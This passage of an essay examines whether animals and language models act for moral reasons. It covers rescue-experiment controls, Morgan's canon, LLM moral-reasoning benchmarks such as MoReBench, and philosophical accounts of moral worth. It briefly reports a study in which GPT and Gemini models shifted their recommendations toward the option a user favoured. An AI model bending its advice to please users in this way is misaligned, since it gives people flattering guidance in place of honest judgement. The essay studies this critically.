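|---|---|---|
| An empty tube | The subject likes the action itself | Offer the same helping action when there is no recipient |
| Release into a separate compartment, from the first session | The subject wants company | Make sure that helping brings no thanks, score or further conversation |
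| A dry pool | The subject responds to a companion, whether or not it is in need | Keep the recipient and its request, but state that it has already finished its work |
| An empty enclosure next door | The subject prefers the larger total | Offer the same two totals when nobody receives the second share |
| An open door to the partner's side | The subject doesn't know who gets what | Give both shares to the model and check that it picks the larger total |
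| One action that helps or blocks | The subject acts whatever the effect | Let the same command help the recipient in one version and harm it in the other |
| An offer of nothing | The subject doesn't know that it can refuse | Include an offer that is worth less than refusing |

The last control has already proved useful, since one of the models in Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game accepted 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. The first control is harder to adapt for models. An empty tube is ordinary to a rat, but a prompt that lets a model help when there is nobody to help is strange, and the model may infer that it is being tested. A recipient that has already finished its work is a more natural comparison.

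### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could also explain it. Under this rule, known as Morgan's canon, researchers would assume that a rat that opens the door wants company until an experiment rules that out. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't exclude the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

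Morgan's canon relies on a ranking of faculties that nobody has established. For example, wanting company is not obviously lower than being upset by another's distress. An explanation that relies on lower faculties is also not always simpler. A critic who attributes the result with the empty tube to boredom, the one with the separate compartment to habit and the one with the dry pool to a dislike of splashing needs three assumptions, while an explanation based on concern for the other rat needs only one.

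The canon makes researchers less likely to credit an animal with a capacity it lacks, but it also makes them more likely to miss a capacity it has. The philosopher Elliott Sober, quoted in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), wrote that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". An alternative to the canon is to ask how well each explanation predicts the result. To use invented numbers, suppose a researcher starts out thinking that a desire for company is four times as likely as concern. If concern makes the dry-pool result eight times as likely as a desire for company does, the odds become two to one in favour of concern. Evidence can therefore overcome an initial preference for the lower explanation before every version of it has been ruled out.

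With language models, it is even less clear which explanation is the lower one. Unlike a rat, a model may have been trained on reports of rescue experiments, and recalling a published result may be easier for it than working out who needs help. The statement that a model "only predicts the next word" describes its output and most of its early training, but is compatible with many processes for arriving at that word. Some critics treat this statement as the lowest explanation. If it counted as a rival explanation under the canon, none of a model's behaviour could be evidence of anything higher.

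### Crediting too much and too little

Morgan wanted to prevent anthropomorphism. For language models, Millière and Rathkopf define it as attributing human qualities to them without justification. Someone who takes a model's rating of "−80" on a pleasantness scale as proof that it is angry makes this mistake.

The primatologist Frans de Waal, who worked on both token experiments, named the opposite error anthropodenial, the refusal to accept, before seeing the evidence, that animals share characteristics with people. De Waal argued that when closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, the processes behind their behaviour are probably alike too, because evolution would otherwise have had to produce the same behaviour twice. This argument is reasonable for chimpanzees, but it doesn't carry over to language models, which share no ancestry with people and resemble them largely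 because developers trained them on human text. A model could still share a capacity with people, but resemblance alone is weaker evidence of this for a model than for a chimpanzee.

A comparison can also overestimate people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for judging other species against an inflated picture of human performance. In List's dictator game, adding the option to take a single dollar from the other player halved the proportion of people who gave anything. A critic who dismisses a model's generosity because a similarly irrelevant-looking change reduces it may therefore be holding the model to a standard that people don't meet.

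Millière and Rathkopf describe two further forms of anthropocentric bias, the unjustified use of human standards. In "auxiliary oversight", a researcher assumes that a model failed a test because it lacks the capacity, and overlooks another cause. In "mechanistic chauvinism", a researcher dismisses a model's success because its method differs from the one people use. For example, a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person uses that method. But a model that has only memorised a table of sums lacks this capacity, because it cannot answer sums outside the table.

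### Competence and performance

Both biases concern the relation between performance, what a subject does in a test, and competence, the underlying capacity the test is meant to reveal. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics in 1965. A student may do well in an exam by cheating, without having the competence, or do badly because of nerves despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf point out that psychologists use the distinction to explain away both success and failure in people, while critics of language models almost always apply it to success.

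In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, an idea borrowed from animal research. An experimenter can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each so that it tests the same capacity in both. Giving models the practice on nested sentences that people had received was one such adjustment.

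In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that some models passed, and others failed, for irrelevant reasons. They used puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Models received the grids either as images or as tables of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour, and also had to state the rule.

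In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. The researchers had assigned each colour a number. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right colour, but its rule was to find the least common numbers, sort them and take the second smallest, which happened to work because of how the colours were numbered. Judged on accuracy alone, the model would have appeared to understand "middle".

The models failed at image puzzles that they partly understood. At medium effort, OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles as tables and only 6% as images, compared with 73% for people, who saw images. Yet a substantial share of the rules the models stated for the images described the intended pattern. The models had trouble reading the size of the grid and producing the correct output. Letting o3 run Python code raised its score on images to 29%. A stated rule may not reflect how a model solved a puzzle,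 but the output matched the rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

### What counts as an irrelevant reason in morality

Whether a failure is relevant depends on the capacity being tested. Trouble reading the size of a grid has nothing to do with grasping the idea of "middle". But suppose a model helps whenever someone points out that a colleague is struggling, yet never notices unprompted. One researcher might treat the failure to notice as something that keeps the model from acting on its concern for others, as poor eyesight might. Another might say that noticing is part of moral competence. Researchers have to decide what the capacity includes before the experiment, or they can excuse any failure afterwards.

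Most moral tests do not check whether the subject notices the morally relevant facts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. All but one asked for verdicts, and almost all used scenarios in which the author had already selected the morally relevant facts. By the survey's count, only one had models pick out those facts from a raw stream of information.

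Distinguishing competence from performance also requires a standard of success, which many of the money games lack. For example, a dictator who gives 28% has neither passed nor failed. When GPT-4o contributed less after writing out its reasoning, there was no way to tell whether the extra steps had revealed its competence or distorted it. Competence is easier to test where some responses are clearly mistaken, as when a responder rejects an offer because it has misread the payoffs, or a helper responds the same way to a recipient in need and one that has finished.

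A test's format can hide an ability to reason morally, just as it can hide an understanding of a pattern. RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model has to take a moral principle, identify what matters in a situation and set out the steps to a verdict. Twelve leading models scored low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the shortfall came from the required output format and the framing of the task.

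### Moral competence and the facsimile problem

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues apply these ideas to morality. They define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence matters because it better predicts what a model will do next. A model that gives good advice about lying because it weighs the harm should also give good advice about a new kind of lie, whereas one that repeats familiar advice may not.

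Haas and colleagues identify the main obstacle as the "facsimile problem", where a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Asking for reasons doesn't solve the problem, because models learn from text that contains the standard dilemmas and centuries of commentary on them, so they can reproduce a good argument as easily as a good verdict. Haas and colleagues propose combining adversarial tests, which try to make an imitator fail, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence.

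The *UAB Reporter* (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes several of these tests with the help of Joshua May, one of the co-authors:

- **Unfamiliar cases.** The researcher writes a dilemma that is unlikely to appear in the training text and where the obvious guess is wrong. One example involves artificial insemination and a very tangled set of family relationships. A model that reacted only to the case's resemblance to a familiar taboo would give itself away.
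- **Changes of format.** The researcher asks the same question in different words, as multiple choice and as an open question. In one earlier study, models gave opposite answers to identical questions in the two formats.
- **Relevant and irrelevant changes.** The researcher alters one fact at a time. It matters whether a lie to one's spouse protects a surprise party, and it doesn't matter whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model's answer should change in the first case only.

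Haas and colleagues also point out that moral norms differ between cultures, so an answer that is competent in one place may be poor in another. No single test can remove this difficulty, and they suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence but thinks that future ones might.

Like the dry pool, the third kind of test keeps most of the situation and removes only what should matter. It also has the same limit, because a model that responds correctly to every change is sensitive to the right facts but might have learned separate rules about parties and weekdays. Correct responses to more unfamiliar cases make this less likely, and evidence from inside the model may also help.

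Results on how well models handle irrelevant details have already changed with newer models and tests. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, found that models outperformed non-experts on standard moral vignettes, but that several did worse than people when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details. That experiment had only 12 cases. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* reports a follow-up with 1,000 generated cases, in which models identified much the same relevant facts with and without the irrelevant details. A very small model failed badly, so the task was not trivial, but Lazar accepts that it may be too easy to distinguish between the better models.

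### The dispute over MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu, Michael Lee and colleagues, is the largest attempt to score moral reasoning rather than verdicts, and it has led to two opposite interpretations. It contains 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI agent has to decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

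The team recruited 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a critically damaging feature to +3 for a critically important one. Another language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted results give a score that the team says runs from 0 to 100.

The team applied the criteria mainly to the models' thinking traces, the text that reasoning models write before they answer. On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations, 53% of those for identifying relevant considerations and only 48% of those for logically weighing the considerations against each other. Chiu and colleagues conclude that gains in mathematics and coding have not fully carried over to moral reasoning.

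These figures partly reflect which text the team graded. For most commercial models, the trace was a generated summary of the thinking, which leaves things out. Gemini 2.5 Pro met just 27% of the criteria for logical weighing in its traces, the lowest figure of all. Yet it had the highest overall score, 75, when Zhu and Lazar (2026) graded the final responses of 13 models in their reanalysis, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* The two measures are not identical, but the model's moral reasoning alone can hardly explain why it came last on one and first on the other.

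Zhu and Lazar's main objection is that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might contain, while the models wrote an analysis, and no sensible analysis would include everything on such a list. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to list criteria too, then checked how much of the philosophers' content appeared in the models' lists. The table gives results for five of the seven models on 100 cases.

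| Model | Score for its own analysis | Philosophers' content captured by its list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 81% |

This is good evidence that the leading models can identify most of the considerations that the philosophers listed, so a lack of knowledge was not the main reason for their lower analysis scores. But Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, did nearly as well as Gemini at writing lists, although its analyses were much worse. Either small models have far more moral knowledge than their answers suggest, or a long list of general points ("considers everyone affected", "admits uncertainty") matches most dilemmas. To test this, the researchers could add a control like the empty tube, scoring each list against the criteria for a different dilemma to see how many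 it met just by being general.

Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' lists contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers' lists, 5,748 against 2,542 across 11 models. Many of the extra points concern how to present an analysis, such as framing the dilemma evenly or suggesting practical steps. The models' advantage in moral content is small, with 1,448 points against the philosophers' 1,330 in the categories that Zhu and Lazar used for consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of a role.

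Zhu and Lazar's last argument concerns the wording of the criteria. They judged that 44% of the published criteria were too narrow, although MoReBench's instructions required each one to fit most good answers. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the narrow ones and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89.

More general criteria would be expected to raise scores, so the size of the rise doesn't show how much of it was a correction. MoReBench's instructions also called for criteria specific to each dilemma, and making criteria more general can remove that specificity. Some of the philosophers' stricter criteria required an answer to mention a consideration and explain how it affected the conclusion. If the rewrite relaxed that requirement, it removed part of the test of how well models weigh considerations, the skill on which they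 had done worst. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90, so the new version barely distinguishes between them.

Lazar is right that a score of 60 or 70 is hard to interpret without a human score, but MoReBench contains something close to one. To check the criteria, 11 experts wrote reasoning of about 500 words for 30 cases, in deliberately weak, medium and strong versions. The three versions got significantly different scores, which is good evidence that the criteria track quality. Strong versions that reached opposite conclusions scored about equally, at 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria don't seem to favour one verdict.

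If those figures are on the same scale as the models' scores, the experts' best work earned 53 to 55 out of 100, less than any of the 13 models in the reanalysis. If they instead follow the printed scoring formula, which allows negative scores, they correspond to about 77, slightly above the best model. The comparison is rough because it covers few cases and longer answers tend to meet more criteria. Either way, the experts' best work fell well short of full marks, so the models' original scores were not clear evidence of weakness.

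Chiu and colleagues have shown that their criteria can be used to distinguish good reasoning from bad, and that models reasoning about a case leave out much of what philosophers consider important. Zhu and Lazar have shown that the models can list most of it when asked. They acknowledge that their results don't establish whether a model's recommendation follows from its analysis, or whether the model reaches its judgements for the right sort of reasons.

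### Reasons that change with the user

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, object that a good justification is poor evidence if the model would have defended the opposite verdict just as well. Haas is a co-author, and the experiment follows the plan of making relevant and irrelevant changes. It used 200 MoReBench dilemmas in 48,000 simulated conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the judge, rating each final recommendation from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

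A relevant new fact moved the models' recommendations by up to 0.66 points on average, while an irrelevant remark about the weather had no effect. A competent adviser would respond the same way, though a remark about the weather is easy to ignore. When the user said at the start which option they favoured, GPT and both Gemini models moved towards it by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, but Claude showed no significant shift.

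The order of the arguments had a larger effect. Each conversation included one argument for the action and one against it, and swapping them reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The recommendation usually agreed with the later argument. Tennant and colleagues compare this to a calculator that gives 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3, and conclude that the underlying reasoning is flawed.

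The comparison with arithmetic is too strong. The researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so a slight push could reverse a recommendation. They also did not repeat identical conversations to measure how many reversals happen by chance. The order of the arguments had a significant effect only when they arrived in separate messages. A user who raises an objection after hearing the model's first response may seem to favour that objection, and a human adviser might well respond to the same hint.

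There is also no human comparison. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order of trolley-style dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. If an order effect proved that a model lacked moral competence, it would prove the same of the philosophers. Having people go through the same conversations, message for message, would show whether the models are less consistent than the human advisers they might replace.

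## What acting for a moral reason requires

Suppose researchers running a rescue experiment had ruled out habit, boredom and a wish for company, and knew that the free rat opened the door because its trapped cagemate was in distress. It would still be unclear whether the rat had acted for a moral reason, which is a consideration, such as another's suffering, that counts morally for or against an action. That depends on what acting for a moral reason requires, and philosophers disagree about this even for people.

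### Three honest shopkeepers

In 1785, Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who would not notice a higher one. He is honest because a good reputation brings in customers. Charging the child more would also cheat her, which is a moral reason to charge her the fair price. The shopkeeper does charge her that price, but the moral reason doesn't influence him, and he would overcharge her if he could do so without anyone finding out.

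Imagine a second shopkeeper, whose master used to beat him for cheating customers who couldn't count. Such customers still make him so nervous that when a child who can't count comes in, he blurts out the correct price. Her vulnerability is morally relevant and causes him to charge the fair price, so he responds to the moral reason. But he doesn't act for that reason, because he isn't trying to treat her fairly. A third shopkeeper charges the fair price because he sees that a higher one would cheat her, so he does act for the moral reason.

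All three shopkeepers charge the child the same amount. A chance to cheat in secret would expose the first. Serving a customer who counts well but can't see the scales would distinguish the other two, because she doesn't make the second nervous, but the third knows that he could cheat her.

Kant himself set a higher standard, holding that an action has moral worth only if the person does it because it is their duty. For Kant, a shopkeeper who is honest because he is fond of his customers acts rightly, but his action has no moral worth. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, quoted in *In praise of animals*, writes that the agent must act "from an interest in the rightness of his action".

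### Huckleberry Finn

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a hard case for this standard. Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, although he believes this is wrong because Jim is legally someone's property. Huck therefore can't be acting from an interest in the rightness of his action, yet many philosophers think he deserves moral credit.

*Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon, 2024) uses the case of Huckleberry Finn to explain the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's account of moral worth. Huck helps Jim because Jim is a friend and a person, and these facts make helping him right. For Arpaly, Huck's motive matters more than his opinion about right and wrong. She holds that people can act for a moral reason without recognising it as moral.

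The philosopher Zoë Johnson King disagrees, arguing that Huck does the right thing by accident because he doesn't understand that the facts that move him make his action right. Her criticism seems too harsh if Huck would reliably help in similar cases. It would be fairer if his loyalty happened to favour the right action only this time, for instance if he would have hidden Jim just as readily from someone Jim had robbed.

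Huck's case doesn't settle the question for animals, because Huck has the concepts of a friend, a person, and right and wrong, even if he misapplies the last two. Arpaly herself denies that dogs act for moral reasons. She thinks a dog can't grasp or track things like friendship or respect for persons, though even unsophisticated people can.

*In praise of animals* challenges this position with the story of Scarlett, a cat who saved her kittens from a fire. If Huck deserves credit because the facts that moved him also made his action right, so does Scarlett, since the danger to her kittens both moved her and made the rescue right. A standard strict enough to exclude Scarlett might also exclude people who do good without thinking about it. This is a good reason not to require reflection, but it may not answer Arpaly, because someone can help a friend without thinking and still understand what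 a friend is.

### Rowlands's moral subjects

The philosopher Mark Rowlands has the most developed argument that some animals act for moral reasons. Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, summarises his book on the subject and distinguishes three categories:

- **A moral patient** has interests that others should take into account.
- **A moral agent** is responsible for its motives and actions, so others can praise or blame it for them.
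- **A moral subject** is at least sometimes moved to act by moral considerations, whether or not it is responsible.

Most people belong to all three. Rowlands thinks animals are moral patients and can be moral subjects, but are not moral agents. His main example is Grace, an elephant who came across Eleanor, the dying matriarch of another family. Grace helped Eleanor to her feet and tried to get her to walk. When Eleanor fell again, Grace seemed very distressed, tried to lift her, and stayed with her for an hour.

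The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some emotions have moral content.
2. Such emotions can move a being to act, and a being that acts on them acts for a moral reason.
3. Some animals have such emotions and act on them.
4. Therefore some animals act for moral reasons, without being responsible for what they do.

Rowlands defends the third premise only as a possibility, and leaves Grace's actual motive to empirical research.

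### Emotions with moral content

The first premise rests on the idea that emotions are about something and can therefore go wrong. Suppose Smith is indignant because Jones snubbed him. If she didn't snub him, his indignation is based on a factual mistake. If she did, but he had been so insufferable that he deserved it, his indignation is misplaced. It is well placed only if it is true that Jones was wrong to snub him.

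Rowlands calls an emotion "morally laden" if it can be well placed only when some moral claim is true. The individual feeling it doesn't need to be able to understand the claim. Grace's distress is well placed only if Eleanor's suffering is bad, so it has moral content even if Grace can't form the thought that suffering is bad.

Some philosophers object that moral motives require some understanding of other minds. Florian Cova, for example, holds that helping someone for good reasons requires caring about them, which involves understanding that they have interests. Monsó, in *Morality without mindreading*, argues that even this is unnecessary. (Mindreading means attributing mental states to others.) Her example is Higgins, whom she later describes as a dog. He becomes sad when he sees Jane crying and wants to comfort her, but has no idea that she feels anything.

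Monsó calls what Higgins has "minimal moral empathy" and gives it four parts. The animal can detect behaviour that expresses distress. A reliable mechanism then makes it catch the distressed individual's emotion. This emotion is about the other's behaviour and includes an urge to comfort the other. A vacuum cleaner might upset Higgins just as much, but its noise isn't morally relevant, whereas crying is a fairly reliable sign of something that is.

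Reliability is probably not enough. If Higgins has no idea what crying expresses, his sadness might mean only that the crying is bad, which is not a moral claim. The second shopkeeper's nerves were also a fairly reliable guide to who was easy to cheat. An experimenter could present the dog with one person who cries without being in distress and another who suffers quietly. Monsó can accept that the dog comforts the first, because she allows that a moral emotion can be misplaced. It would be stronger evidence that the dog was responding only to the noise if it ignored the second person despite seeing other signs of her suffering.

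### Stepping back from a motive

One objection to the second premise is that an emotion may cause an action without being a reason for it. Monsó accepts that this can happen. Some ants free nestmates from a snare, probably because a chemical signal triggers the behaviour without any thought or feeling. She regards that signal as a mere cause. She thinks Higgins's sadness comes closer to being a reason because it is about Jane and is what he should feel in the circumstances.

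The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard would say that Higgins still has no normative reason, meaning a reason that bears on what one ought to do. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) quotes her account of how animals and people differ. An animal can be aware of something as frightening and run from it, but a person can also be aware of being afraid and of wanting to run, and can therefore ask whether to do so. Korsgaard thinks morality consists in making such judgements and acting on them, so in her view Grace's behaviour is not moral, however kind it looks.

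Rowlands reconstructs the reasoning behind this view in four steps. Individuals who can examine their motives have control over them, so it makes sense to say that they should act on a motive or resist it. A motive has a claim on them only if it makes sense to say this, and only motives with such a claim are moral. Rowlands compares an animal that can't examine its motives to a cork bobbing on the sea.

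According to Hooley's *Moral Animals?*, Rowlands replies that examining a motive raises the same problem of control as the motive itself. Rowlands imagines Myshkin, a kind man who can't examine his motives. If Myshkin has no control over his kindness, a more reflective person may have no control over the judgement that kindness is right, since that judgement can depend on circumstances as trivial as whether the room smells clean. Examining the judgement raises the same problem about that further examination.

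This is a strong reply to the claim that reflection automatically provides control, but a weaker one to Korsgaard's other idea, that a consideration is a reason only for someone who can ask whether it justifies the action. Unlike Myshkin, a reflective person can ask that question, even though they may have little control over the answer. Rowlands has to reject this idea separately, which he does by treating reasons as external, so that Eleanor's suffering is a reason for Grace to help whether or not Grace can recognise it as one.

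Young children are a problem for Korsgaard's view. Simoneau-Gilbert cites research in which most children under nine treated the rule against harming members of other groups as a mere convention. Children reliably weigh different moral principles and act on the result only towards the end of primary school. On this view, a five-year-old who shows great concern for her classmates is therefore not acting morally. Kantians can accept this and treat the child's kindness as preparation for morality, but many people would find that hard to believe.

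Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, argues that acting for a moral reason requires control but not reflection. She discusses a dog that pulled an injured dog off a busy highway. Fear was a reason to stay away and concern was a reason to help, and she argues that the dog could choose between them without being aware of either as a reason. This fits ordinary experience, since people often choose how to react to someone without reflecting on their own motives. But her account relies on the controversial theory that an agent can start an action without prior events making it inevitable.

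Ring (2014), in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, makes another objection to the second premise. She argues that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons but don't act for them, because to act for a moral reason, an individual must be able to track it. In Rowlands's account, an emotion can track a moral claim that the animal could never think of, so it is mainly an observer who connects the emotion to the claim. Like the second shopkeeper, Grace might do what the reason favours because of the morally relevant fact, without that fact being her reason.

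Ring's objection is convincing for an animal that reacts to a single cue, but weaker for one that adjusts its help to what the other needs, as Grace seemed to do when she first lifted Eleanor and then tried to get her to walk. Such flexibility is some evidence that the animal itself is keeping track of the other's condition. Despite her objection, Ring goes further than Rowlands and argues that some animals are responsible moral agents because they have social practices with norms about harm and sharing.

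### What moved the gorilla?

The third premise is an empirical claim, and the evidence usually fits more than one motive. In 1996, a three-year-old boy fell about twenty feet into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois. A gorilla called Binti Jua picked him up, cradled him, growled at other gorillas that came near, and carried him to zoo staff. She may have been concerned for him. But, as Hooley notes, staff had used stuffed toys to teach her how to care for a baby, so she may have taken the unconscious boy for another toy.

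Rowlands points out that such explanations don't always exclude a moral emotion. The training could explain why Binti Jua knew how to hold a child, and concern could explain why she picked this one up. But this shows only that the story is compatible with concern.

Helping is better evidence of a moral reason when the helper gives something up to do it. In experiments published in 1964, most rhesus monkeys stopped operating a device that gave them food but also gave another monkey a painful shock. One of them went without food for 12 days. The monkeys clearly wanted to avoid something, but it may have been either the other monkey's pain or just an upsetting sight.

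The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that an animal that merely catches another's distress may experience it like bad music that it wants to turn off. It could do that by leaving instead of helping. He concludes that only a creature that represents the other's distress will still be motivated to help when leaving is easy. Monsó replies that an emotion about the other's behaviour can also persist after the animal has left. She adds that understanding someone's suffering doesn't guarantee that one will help, since people change the channel when the news is too sad.

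Monsó's reply shows that mindreading may not be necessary, but Nichols's test is still useful. If a rat with an easy way out leaves its trapped cagemate, it probably wanted to end its own discomfort. If it stays and opens the door, its distress is more likely to be about the cagemate, as Monsó's definition requires.

Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, says that a moral motive cannot be proved directly, and describes a two-stage approach. Researchers first find out whether a species has the capacities that moral behaviour requires. They then have to show that a moral motive is the best available explanation of a particular behaviour.

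### Moral reasons without responsibility

On this view, acting for moral reasons is separate from being responsible. To illustrate the general point, Rowlands imagines that his wife has hypnotised him to feel an overwhelming desire to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". The desire moves him, but nobody can praise or blame him for mopping. Monsó gives the more relevant example of a child who bullies others. We can call the behaviour morally bad without holding the child fully responsible.

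Rowlands also thinks it absurd to hold animals responsible. In a passage that Simoneau-Gilbert quotes, he imagines a court trying a pig called Babe for stealing turnips. He thinks it would be ridiculous to execute Babe, or to give a lighter punishment on the grounds that Babe was only partly responsible. Simoneau-Gilbert objects that this confuses moral responsibility with legal responsibility. A young child can be morally responsible to some degree without being a suitable defendant.

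Delon argues that the separation is hard to maintain. According to one prominent theory, people are responsible for actions that express goodwill, ill will or indifference. Goodwill is concern for what is in fact good or right, so Huck has it despite his beliefs. If Grace's distress is also real moral concern, this theory makes her responsible for helping Eleanor. Rowlands could then accept that some animals are responsible, or say that their motives are moral only in a weak sense.

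If Delon accepts that animals are responsible, he must also accept that they may deserve blame as well as praise. He mentions orcas that torment baby seals and chimpanzees that kill infants, behaviour that people rarely discuss when they praise kind animals.

Delon's preferred solution is to distinguish two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to a dog if it reflects well or badly on the dog's character. The dog is accountable only if others can reasonably demand that it answer for what it did, and a dog could not understand that demand. Delon is inclined to accept attributability for some animals and reject accountability. This preserves most of Rowlands's view, but it makes moral subjects responsible in one sense. Delon's argument also depends on the theory of goodwill, and someone who rejects that theory can keep Rowlands's original distinction.

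It is also unclear what makes people accountable when animals are not. Rowlands says it is understanding, which comes in degrees. Hooley objects that an addict may understand exactly what she is doing and still have too little control to be responsible. Musschenga combines the two ideas. He argues that people are responsible even for habits they don't think about, because they can deliberately intervene in them, while animals can interrupt their habits but not deliberately.

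### Four candidate conditions

The debate produces four candidate conditions for acting for a moral reason:

- **Sensitivity.** The individual's behaviour depends on morally relevant facts, such as whether someone is suffering. All of these philosophers require at least this much. Kant's self-interested shopkeeper fails this condition, and the nervous one meets it, at least with customers who can't count.
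- **The right causal role.** The moral reason has to produce the behaviour in the right way. Sorell, in *Sorell vs Rowlands*, who is sceptical about animal morality, says that the reasons must "operate to produce the relevant behaviour", and Rowlands agrees. For Rowlands and Monsó, an emotion about the other's distress can fill this role. Ring also requires that the individual can track the reason.
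- **Concepts or understanding.** Cova requires an understanding that others have interests, and Arpaly a grasp of such things as friendship. Johnson King requires the individual to understand that the action is right, and Korsgaard requires an awareness of one's grounds as grounds. Rowlands and Monsó require none of these, although both think that responsibility depends on understanding.
- **Control.** Korsgaard requires the ability to step back from a motive and decide whether to act on it. Schrynemakers requires only the ability to choose between motives, which may be unconscious. Rowlands and Arpaly don't require control through reflection.

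Researchers can test sensitivity most directly, by changing whether the other individual needs help. To test the causal role, they can offer an easy escape or separate suffering from its usual signs. They can partly test control by checking whether an animal holds back an urge that would harm another. According to Hooley, Rowlands reports that his dog Hugo could do this. But no experiment can settle whether an animal also needs to understand that its action is right, because the disagreement is about what acting for a moral reason means.

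## Whether artificial agents act for moral reasons

The conditions for acting for a moral reason come from debates about people and animals, and the doubts about each condition change when it is applied to language models. Grace the elephant could not say why she helped the dying matriarch, though she seemed distressed about her. A language model can explain at length why it helped but may feel nothing.

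| Condition | Main doubt about animals | Main doubt about language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | Whether they respond to another's need or to something that comes with it, such as company | Whether they respond to need or to a cue in the wording |
| **The right causal role** | Whether their emotion is about the other individual | Whether anything like concern connects the need to the choice |
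| **Concepts or understanding** | Whether they have moral concepts at all | Whether they grasp the moral words they use so fluently |
| **Control** | Whether they can hold back an impulse | Whether the reasoning they write governs what they do |

One can also ask whether language models act at all, a question that hardly comes up for elephants. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that every animal capable of rational planning can also start an action, whereas a language model can analyse a problem in depth and remain entirely passive.

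### A moral agent that feels nothing

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a group of philosophers and engineers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent but have no way of making it conscious. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as the way pain hurts. The robot could still store information and reason with it. Semler argues that it could have four capacities that moral agency requires:

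- **Action.** Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and people often have these without any accompanying feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take a passport there, although the belief doesn't feel like anything.
- **Moral concepts.** The robot wouldn't know how pain feels, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad.
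- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** The robot could notice that a quick route home would injure a bystander, count this against the route, and choose differently if the bystander were not there.
- **Moral understanding.** The robot could follow an explanation of why an act is wrong, explain it in its own words, and apply the explanation to a similar case.

The claim about understanding is the most open to dispute. Most of the supporting examples involve people who lack a particular experience, such as someone who has never been a refugee but understands why being one matters morally. These people are all conscious, so the examples don't show that an entity with no experience at all could understand the same thing. Semler acknowledges that this part of the argument is speculative, and concludes that critics should at least explain what feeling adds.

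Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that moral agency without consciousness is possible. Semler doesn't think simple chatbots are moral agents. A language model's lack of feeling would not rule out moral agency, but researchers would still have to find out whether the model has the four capacities.

### Whether valuing requires feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that an agent must be able to feel in order to act for moral reasons. A moral zombie would behave exactly like a person, giving to charity and protecting the vulnerable, but would feel no pleasure, pain, guilt or empathy. Suppose it is standing on someone's foot, and that person asks it to move because it is hurting them. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it moves for that reason, because it has never felt pain. For a being that feels nothing, "values" are at most items on a list, each with a number for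 its importance. Véliz concludes that such a being cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

Véliz's argument depends on the premise that valuing requires feeling. She argues that when we imagine the consequences of our actions, we may flinch at the thought of hurting someone because we remember what pain is like. She also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack remorse and don't seem to appreciate morality.

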